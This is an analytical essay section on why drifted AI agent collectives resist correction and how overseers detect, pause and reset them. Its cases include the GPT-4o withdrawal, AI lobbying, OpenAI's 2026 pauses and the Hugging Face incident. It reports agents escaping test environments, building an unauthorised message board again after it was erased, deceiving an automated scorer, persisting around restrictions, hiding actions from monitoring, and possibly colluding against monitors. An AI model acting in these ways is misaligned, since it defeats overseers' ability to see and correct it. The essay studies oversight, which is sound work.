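Opposition doesn't require a wealthy minority. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a majority can vote down a change that would benefit a majority, even if all voters are rational, don't mind risk and know how many of them will gain.

Take 100 people who are voting on a correction. Forty of them know that they will gain 1. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 therefore expects

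(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

and votes against. The correction fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained by it.

The same uncertainty can help a bad proposal pass. Suppose 10 of 100 voters know they will gain 9. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 9 and 70 will lose 2, but none of them knows which. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.4, so all 100 vote in favour. Afterwards, 70 people find that they have lost, and they can repeal the change at the next vote. The voters who rejected the correction in the first example never learn who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik call this a bias towards the status quo.

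"Resistance to Reform", a 1991 paper by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, addresses why businesses opposed trade reforms that they later defended. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened their economies to foreign trade against the wishes of business. Once the new policies were in place, business became their strongest defender. We would expect this if many firms hadn't known beforehand that they would gain.

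People may also change their minds for another reason. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on their paper in the same journal, points out that people respond to a reform by moving into the activities it rewards. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known how they would fare. Support for a correction may therefore grow once an overseer has imposed it.

Drift also gives firms a stake in its results, and nobody has to vote for it before it begins. In the sign-off case, few firms would have agreed at the outset to abolish human reading. After some years of daily releases, they have promised customers fast updates and hired people to manage agents, so firms that would once have voted against the drifted state may now vote to keep it.

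Better information would help in the first example. An overseer who could identify 11 of the 20 hidden winners would have 51 votes. The other 49 would be more firmly opposed than before, since 40 of them really will lose, but they would be outnumbered. A six-month trial in which a few firms of different kinds went back to reading code might supply that information.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the clearest recent case of an AI system that people defended against its developer. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates from the company's records that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

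The withdrawal of GPT-4o was a product update, but also partly a correction. OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The company had already reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August. About 13 percent of the posts described relying on the model for work, and about 27 percent described attachment to it as a companion. One user called its loss a huge blow to their creative business, and others said they were grieving for a friend. Loss of choice seems to have turned private complaints into political ones. Of 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52 percent made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15 percent of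 the rest. Lai treats this pattern as suggestive because the first group is so small.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. A developer could produce this result by accident when training a model to please people. The model would not need to have a goal, because the resistance would come entirely from its users.

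In late September 2025, after OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI could therefore correct some of the behaviour that worried it without withdrawing GPT-4o again, although many users objected to the switching too.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users had needed time to move their work to other models, that it had since made newer models warmer and their personalities more adjustable, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the opposition, because it counts all users, while OpenAI had restored the model only for paying ones. According to Wu, protest peaked around the retirement date, but this time the company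 didn't reverse its decision. Business and education customers could keep using the model in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The users had delayed the withdrawal by about six months. Wu's study of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 gives some idea of what they wanted. A language model sorted the posts into categories, and checks on the sorting are incomplete, so the percentages are provisional. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent asked OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them, and 42 percent asked it to restore or keep the model. Only about 1 percent asked for compensation or other redress. Money would have addressed few of these demands, but an overseer could have met part of what users asked for by giving explanations and longer notice, neither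 of which is expensive.

About 3.5 percent of the posts with demands asked for the model's long-term preservation or for ways to use it independently, including publication of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer, so if OpenAI had agreed to publish them in August, it couldn't have completed the withdrawal in February.

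### What AI companies spend on politics

Users had to persuade one company, which could switch the model off whenever it chose. When a legislature has to make the correction, opponents can try to influence who sits in it and what its members hear.

More than 3,500 lobbyists, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI in Washington in 2025 (Public Citizen, *Generative Influence*). They received a record sum of almost $130 million for it (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). The leading AI developers' spending grew fast from a low level. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million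 and the chip designer Nvidia $2.15 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). The $7.5 million in that title is a watchdog's estimate, while the filings add up to $5.79 million. Nvidia's figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two because it uses a different accounting method. Meta spent more than any of them, at $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

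Not all of this lobbying opposes correction. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists discussed export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects. OpenAI's discussions covered safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could make it easier for companies to reach the kind of agreement that the boards in Critch's production web failed to reach.

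Election spending shows more clearly who wants what. Two networks of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposite sides in the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from the president of OpenAI, Greg Brockman, and from technology investors, and it favours light federal regulation. Public First started some months later to counter it, and its donors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. These are the results as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives them, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

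| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the spending on that contest a little lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries.

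Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but this is weak evidence of its influence because many of them were running in safe seats. The group also spent more than $4.1 million on a losing Senate candidate in South Carolina. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly backed state rules that its donors opposed. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. By late October, according to Sledge, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

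But a group can prevent a law without winning most elections. NDTV Profit notes that a federal law must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, which makes stopping or diluting a bill much easier than passing one. If a bill has an 80 percent chance at each of these three stages, it becomes law about 51 percent of the time. Opponents who halve its chance at one stage reduce this to 26 percent, while supporters who make one stage certain raise it only to 64 percent. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future said that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the 100-member Senate.

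### People with a stake who favour correction

The election also shows that the AI industry is divided. Both networks drew largely on technology money, and the one that wanted stricter rules spent more. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he dropped the second donation after the campaign against Bores, amid heavy criticism from OpenAI employees.

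In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the pace of the most advanced AI development. Wu notes that signatories had to prove where they worked. One of them was an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who in November 2025 had called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and hoped that it would "die soon". Some of the company's users, by contrast, fought to keep the model.

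These employees earn their living from AI, so predicting their politics from their income alone would have given the wrong answer. The letter is good evidence that some insiders would support a correction. It is weaker evidence of what they would give up for it, because signing a letter requires much less of someone than slowing down their own company does.

Companies can also have selfish reasons to want regulation. Each of the competing software firms would earn more if all of them read the changes, but would lose out if it were the only one to do so. Such a firm will fight any demand to go first but welcome a rule that binds everyone. An overseer who heard only its objections to acting alone might wrongly conclude that it opposes correction altogether. A company may also support a rule because its rivals would find the rule harder to meet.

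A voluntary agreement leaves the competitive problem in place. Infobae reports that on 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and external audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". If a company can gain by quietly ignoring its promise, the agreement will last only if the audits lead to consequences that outweigh the gain.

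### Bargaining with the defenders

The sceptic can accept all of this and still claim to be mostly right. If people are defending a drifted collective, part of its resistance is deliberate and is a matter of ordinary politics, where opponents can be identified and their demands known. OpenAI could give GPT-4o's users more time and a warmer successor, but concessions like these can't reduce resistance that comes from a threshold or a fitness cost.

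Compensation can work when a correction is worth more to the winners than it costs the losers. In the example of the five companies, the government could charge each user $60 a year and pay each company $12 million. Each user would still be $40 better off, and each company would be $2 million better off. However, other companies would learn that they could profit by acquiring a stake in the next drift.

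The 100 voters can also bargain. If the 40 who are sure to gain each hand over 0.6 when the correction passes, the other 60 get 0.4 each. Those 60 then expect to gain about 0.07 each instead of losing about 0.33, and the correction passes unanimously. A promise to compensate the 40 actual losers later would be worth less than immediate payment, because the 60 winners would by then be a majority and could vote to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik raise this problem. Without some payment or better information, these voters are harder to deal with than a lobby, because they have no leader to negotiate with and most of them oppose the correction only because they can't tell how it would affect them.

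Defenders who organise can change their methods, unlike structural resistance. When spending on a famous contest in New York turned voters and employees against the groups that oppose strict regulation, those groups moved towards safe seats, where they attracted less attention. A barrier that would hold against drift alone may therefore fail if the collective has organised defenders, who can look for a way to remove it.

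Defenders of the drift may also need only to delay its correction. In the earlier table of rising costs, correcting a constant harm was well worth doing in year 1 but no longer in year 4. Defenders who delayed the correction for those three years could then disband, and the overseer would still have good reason not to make it. By contrast, the six-month delay that GPT-4o's users won did little to prevent its retirement, because OpenAI improved the alternatives in that time and most people moved to them, which made the withdrawal easier.

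## Detecting, stopping and resetting AI collectives from outside

To correct a drifted collective, an overseer has to notice the drift, find out what sustains it, change enough of the collective at once, and keep the old behaviour from returning. With footbinding and antibiotic resistance, some of these steps took decades or failed. AI systems are easier to work on because an overseer can copy them, restore an earlier version or switch them off, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace every copy with a single update.

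### Corrections that cost almost nothing

These powers give the sceptic a better argument than the lack of an opponent does. The drifting collective from the first section closes a fifth of the gap to its resting point of 10 in each period. If every push back to 0 takes engineers' time, the overseer may eventually stop paying for it. But if a program restores every agent to its original state at the end of each period, then, leaving chance aside, the collective never gets further than 2 units from where people want it. The pull is as strong as before, but the overseer can repeat the correction indefinitely at almost no expense.

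Saved software also avoids some of the problems that make reversal harder over time. A model saved last year keeps all the abilities it had then, while an engineer who stops reading code may forget how to do it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o in less than a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

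OpenAI did not intend the update to make its model flatter users. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This case strongly supports the sceptic, but the conditions were unusually favourable. One company ran every copy, the faulty version was a few days old, and the previous version was ready to use. OpenAI had the same technical control over the model in August 2025, but user protests delayed its retirement by about six months.

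### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that the agents that attacked Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which runs programs in separate compartments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further stops, including one in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A separate incident in September led to another pause.

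| When | What OpenAI stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | The container service, and research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Staff restarted runs individually under tighter controls |
| By 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training stopped for two weeks |
| By 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
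| September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |

Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models that summer and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its test environments. Some reached the live internet, and some found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and blocked internet access.

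Outside checks on those repairs are incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October.

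The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop valuable work even when it has competitors. However, each company stopped only systems it controlled. OpenAI's decision didn't interrupt its rivals' agents or anyone's copy of a published model. A pause also doesn't by itself correct the behaviour, which may return unless the company changes something before it restarts.

Stopping was disruptive, too. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought great cost and delays to its research. By then, according to Help Net Security, its agents were doing some of the troubleshooting that support staff used to do. A company that switches off such agents loses help it might need to investigate what went wrong.

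### Noticing drift that breaks no rule

An overseer can detect drift only by tracking something that changes when behaviour changes. Rath proposes an index for groups of agents that combines 12 measures, such as how similar their answers to equivalent requests are, which tools they use, how often they agree and how often a person has to step in. The index compares the agents' current behaviour with their first 20 interactions. A score of 1 means perfect stability, and the overseer gets a warning when the score stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

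Such an index would catch many changes, but part of it would mislead an overseer in the lapsed sign-off case. Rath treats frequent human intervention as the ultimate sign of drift. Engineers there intervene less and less because they have stopped reading, so that measure would improve as the drift got worse. The index also needs a good baseline. If the first 20 interactions already contain the unwanted habit, the index will not count it as drift.

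Tests of individual agents can miss what happens between them. Anderson notes that the published safety reports on new models contain almost no tests of groups. He also describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude to split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and give them to separate agents, so monitoring failed to recognise the attack. The same problem can arise without anyone planning it, as in the sign-off case, where each firm's standing approval for small changes looked reasonable by itself.

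A warning can also fail because nobody acts on it. Before OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update because the formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. It had no test for flattery at that stage of its process.

In the Hugging Face incident, parts of OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour weeks before anyone stopped it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting unauthorised internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June that responders traced to the board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The leaders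 who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how important the board was.

OpenAI has since made its response more automatic. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. After the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company had already studied that behaviour in detail, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the system would recognise an unfamiliar kind of drift.

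The monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. A script that has its owner's permission to fill in an approval field does none of these things. To catch that, an overseer would have to measure whether people still understand and make the decisions the rule was meant to leave to them, for example by planting faulty changes and counting how many the engineers find.

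### Finding the cause by rerunning the collective

An overseer can study the causes of drift in software in a way that governments can't study traffic or public opinion. If it has access to all the agents and their files, it can copy the collective, change one thing and run the copy to see whether the drift returns. These are some comparisons that would help in the sign-off case:

| Change in the copy | Likely cause if the drift stops |
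|---|---|
| Fresh agents with the old shared files | Something the old agents remembered |
| Old agents with clean shared files | Notes, code or settings in those files |
| All agents changed, after changing a few had failed | A convention |
| No loss of customers for slower releases | Competition |

Several causes may act together, so removing one may have no visible effect. An overseer might have to test removing them in different combinations, and four possible causes give 16 combinations, including the one in which none is removed.

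OpenAI made a simple comparison of this kind after the July incident. The models in that evaluation had run without many of the protections in its public products. OpenAI found that a model's rate of trying to compromise the systems around it could fall by more than a factor of 100 when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of public ChatGPT. This is encouraging for overseers, because they can change such a setting for every agent in it without retraining the model. But the test measured a dangerous act by individual models, and a group's habit may not respond in the same way.

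The method is weaker when people are part of the collective, because an overseer can't copy a firm's customers or employees. Researchers can use language models as substitutes for them. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg simulated a simple social network of AI agents with political profiles, which could post, repost and follow one another. Three familiar problems appeared: users mostly followed others on their own political side, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more partisan users gained more influence.

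Larooij and Törnberg then tried six interventions. They showed posts in chronological order, reduced the prominence of popular accounts, promoted posts from the other political side, promoted posts likely to build understanding between the sides, hid figures such as follower counts, and hid users' biographies. The improvements were modest, and some interventions eased one problem but worsened another. Chronological ordering spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme content. Promoting posts likely to build understanding weakened the link between partisanship and engagement but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

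Every user in the simulation received each change at the same time, so a failure to coordinate can't explain these results. Larooij and Törnberg suspect a feedback loop in the network. Users repost what provokes a reaction, reposts bring their authors new followers, and the resulting connections determine what people see next. If they're right, an overseer with complete control of the display could still fail, because the cause lies in how users repost and follow each other.

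The experiment compares networks that ran with and without each change. It doesn't repair a network that has already drifted, so it doesn't directly test correction. The users were also simulated by language models, which imitate people imperfectly, and real users might have behaved differently. The experiment is still useful evidence that a collective can keep an unwanted pattern even when no member aims for it and every member receives the same intervention.

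### When one fix reaches every copy

Copies of a model often behave alike, which can make their mistakes spread quickly. Anthropic had a group of agents manage queues for a system that could handle only a limited number of requests. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The system became almost unusable because many agents had the same idea, whereas one agent doing this would have been only a nuisance.

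The same similarity may make correction easier. A developer could test a "wait" instruction on 50 copies before sending it to the rest. If it worked on all 50 and they were a representative sample, the developer could be fairly confident that it would fail on fewer than about 6 percent of the others.

Anthropic didn't test this, and its results concern the spread of errors. It also expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. Success in a trial on fresh copies might therefore not carry over to agents that have worked at different firms for months. A system that delivers corrections quickly can also deliver mistakes just as quickly, and OpenAI's flattering update reached users through the same central system that later removed it.

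#### Several developers

When several developers supply the agents in a collective, no single developer can update all of them. Suppose three companies supply 40, 35 and 25 percent of the agents, and the collective follows a convention with a critical mass of 43 percent. If the largest company corrects all its agents, it still falls short of the critical mass, so its agents will do worse than the others until they go back to the old practice. Any two of the companies could change the convention together. The overseer therefore needs an agreement between only two suppliers, which is better than having to persuade several hundred software firms.

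But even if a developer can update every agent, it doesn't necessarily control how its customers use them. The software firms write the agents' instructions, choose their tools and set their deadlines. A new model that recommends human review won't restore it if a firm's release system still accepts unreviewed changes.

#### Published weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version, but the owner of each older copy decides whether to install it. How much this matters depends on what sustains the drift. Suppose developers run 60 percent of the agents themselves and correct them all, while the other 40 percent run on published weights and remain uncorrected. For the convention described above, 60 percent is well over the critical mass, so the remaining owners will have reason to install the correction too.

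When owners compete, those who keep the old version gain an advantage over those who have switched. The 40 percent of agents still running the old version could then pressure the other 60 percent to drift again. A regulator could still fine the firms that use the old copies or restrict what they may sell, but it would be regulating many users instead of a few developers.

### Enough responses for what may go wrong

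The overseer also needs a wide enough range of responses. Chin and colleagues draw on the law of requisite variety, set out in 1956 by W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, which holds that a system can keep conditions within a target range only if its responses are varied enough to counter the disturbances it faces. For example, a heating system needs enough power for a blizzard as well as for a mild day. It also has to act often enough, since a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would be useless however powerful the heater was.

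The simplest version of the law is a matter of counting. Suppose a collective can go wrong in 12 ways and an overseer has three responses. If the same response to two different problems always leads to two different results, the overseer can't reduce the number of possible results below

12 / 3 = 4

If only one of those results is acceptable, three responses aren't enough. The overseer would need 12.

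The counting rule applies only when different problems lead to different results, so it doesn't cover an off switch, which has the same result whatever was wrong. That one response deals with all 12 problems, which is a strong point in the sceptic's favour. But switching off the collective stops everything it runs, which is acceptable only if people can do without it for a while. If it runs their payments or electricity, the overseer needs responses that repair the fault while the service continues.

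Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and hold that only what it will do keeps an entity in control. On 27 June, OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation in which its agents were using the message board, but its staff chose not to. A company might likewise have a perfect off switch and never use it because an interruption would hurt its revenue. An overseer's control therefore depends on its incentives as well as its technology.

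An overseer doesn't need a separate response for every agent. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that offers its drivers a bonus for meeting delivery targets and leaves them to deal with the traffic. A regulator could similarly make software firms liable for faults in code that nobody has read, and let each firm work out how to get code read again. The firms would supply much of the variety of responses, although they might find ways to meet only the letter of the rule.

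Rules that hold members closely to the overseer's aims also usually limit what the members can do when something unexpected happens. Norms and beliefs change in ways that a system's designers may not see, so a set of responses that is wide enough today may be too narrow later.

### Habits that survive a reset

After a reset, a habit can survive in shared memory, code and documents. Suppose the overseer in the sign-off case replaces every agent with a fresh copy, and each copy reads five randomly chosen files before it starts work. If one file in ten explains how to fill in the approval field with a script, about 41 percent of the copies will read the explanation. If the overseer also removes the explanation from nine tenths of those files, only about 5 percent will.

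The overseer may not have to find every file. If each agent with the habit leaves notes that lead two others to adopt it, the number of such agents doubles with each generation. If the notes lead fewer than one other agent to adopt it on average, the habit dies out. Deleting notes sooner, or having agents ignore instructions from unapproved sources, could bring that average below one.

Anderson has a related worry about shared surroundings. Many agents may work in the same company's code or use the same popular website, and a single feature of that code or website could make them all misbehave at once. He also cites research that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

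Shared memory can also help preserve good behaviour. In Rath's simulated workflows, groups with an explicit long-term memory kept 21 percent more of their stability than groups that relied on their conversation history. Memory preserves whatever people or agents put in it, so an overseer has reason to protect a good record rather than erase everything.

#### The message board that came back

The message board at OpenAI is the best-known case of agents restoring something that people had removed. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some left notes in a shared store of software packages, and others found them and replied. In early July their activity caused the store to fail. Security staff rebuilt it, which also erased the board. On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks set up another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra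 and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents took part over the next few days, and counts more than 70,000 messages and files.

Staff rebuilt the store in response to an outage and to remove known weaknesses, so the erasure wasn't a deliberate correction. The agents still had the same kind of difficult tasks and the same reason to look for help. If staff had tried to end the communication and failed, that would have been much better evidence that it resisted correction.

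The case is also weak evidence about drift without a goal, because many of the agents shared one. The agents had different tasks within one evaluation, and many couldn't solve theirs honestly. Wijk and colleagues found that those agents had a common objective, to deceive the automated scorer, and that some of them assigned work to others to achieve it.

The episode does show, more narrowly, that the notes alone didn't sustain the practice, because the agents built a new board even though the old notes were gone. OpenAI believes that training some agents to work in groups led others to seek each other out, and it found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Cleaning the files wouldn't remove a tendency the model had learned in training.

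Ending the agents' runs worked better than erasing their notes, at least for a time. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had finished, including those of every agent that the investigators had identified as a central coordinator of the attack. Activity directed at Hugging Face then fell considerably. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the end of those runs and partly to the lack of useful results, so it is unclear how much losing the coordinators contributed.

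Barriers may also become less dependable as individual agents become more persistent. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while a model built for long tasks often kept looking for ways around it. A collective without a goal can still get past a barrier if its members pursue their own tasks persistently enough.

#### What continuing maintenance might achieve

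Rath tests three ways to slow drift, but only in simulation. The scores below come from his stability index, at the start and after 200 further interactions:

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Summarising and pruning the agents' histories | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Giving work to stable agents and resetting drifting ones | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Showing agents examples of their early behaviour | 0.93 | 0.86 |
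| All three | 0.94 | 0.89 |

With all three measures, the score fell less than a fifth as far as it did without them. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach the warning level of 0.75 after about 760 interactions instead of about 140. The measures therefore postpone the problem but don't remove it. They also increased the computing required by 23 percent and the typical completion time by 9 percent.

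OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it monitors, although the share varies widely between tasks. A developer can sustain that if it values safety enough or if its rivals have to do the same. Otherwise, competition gives it a reason to monitor less once people start to forget an incident, and the collective could then drift again even if the agents themselves haven't changed.

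### Overseers that use AI

Overseers may also depend on the kind of system they oversee. OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. This would help with collectives that are too fast or too large for people to follow. But if the monitor is a copy of the agents it monitors, it may share their mistakes.

Suppose agents introduce a fault in 50 of every 1,000 changes, and a reviewer misses one fault in ten. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the agents' errors, 5 faulty changes get through. If the reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the agents, all 50 get through, and ten copies of that reviewer would do no better than one. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors run on a different model, ideally from another family of models.

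A different monitor won't be enough if training rewards the behaviour the monitor is meant to prevent. Anderson warns that models under such pressure may learn to misbehave more subtly or even to collude against the monitor. In the sign-off case, that could happen if developers rewarded agents for getting changes accepted quickly and penalised only the shortcuts that a monitor caught. To avoid this, developers would have to reward careful review itself, and they would first need a way to recognise it.
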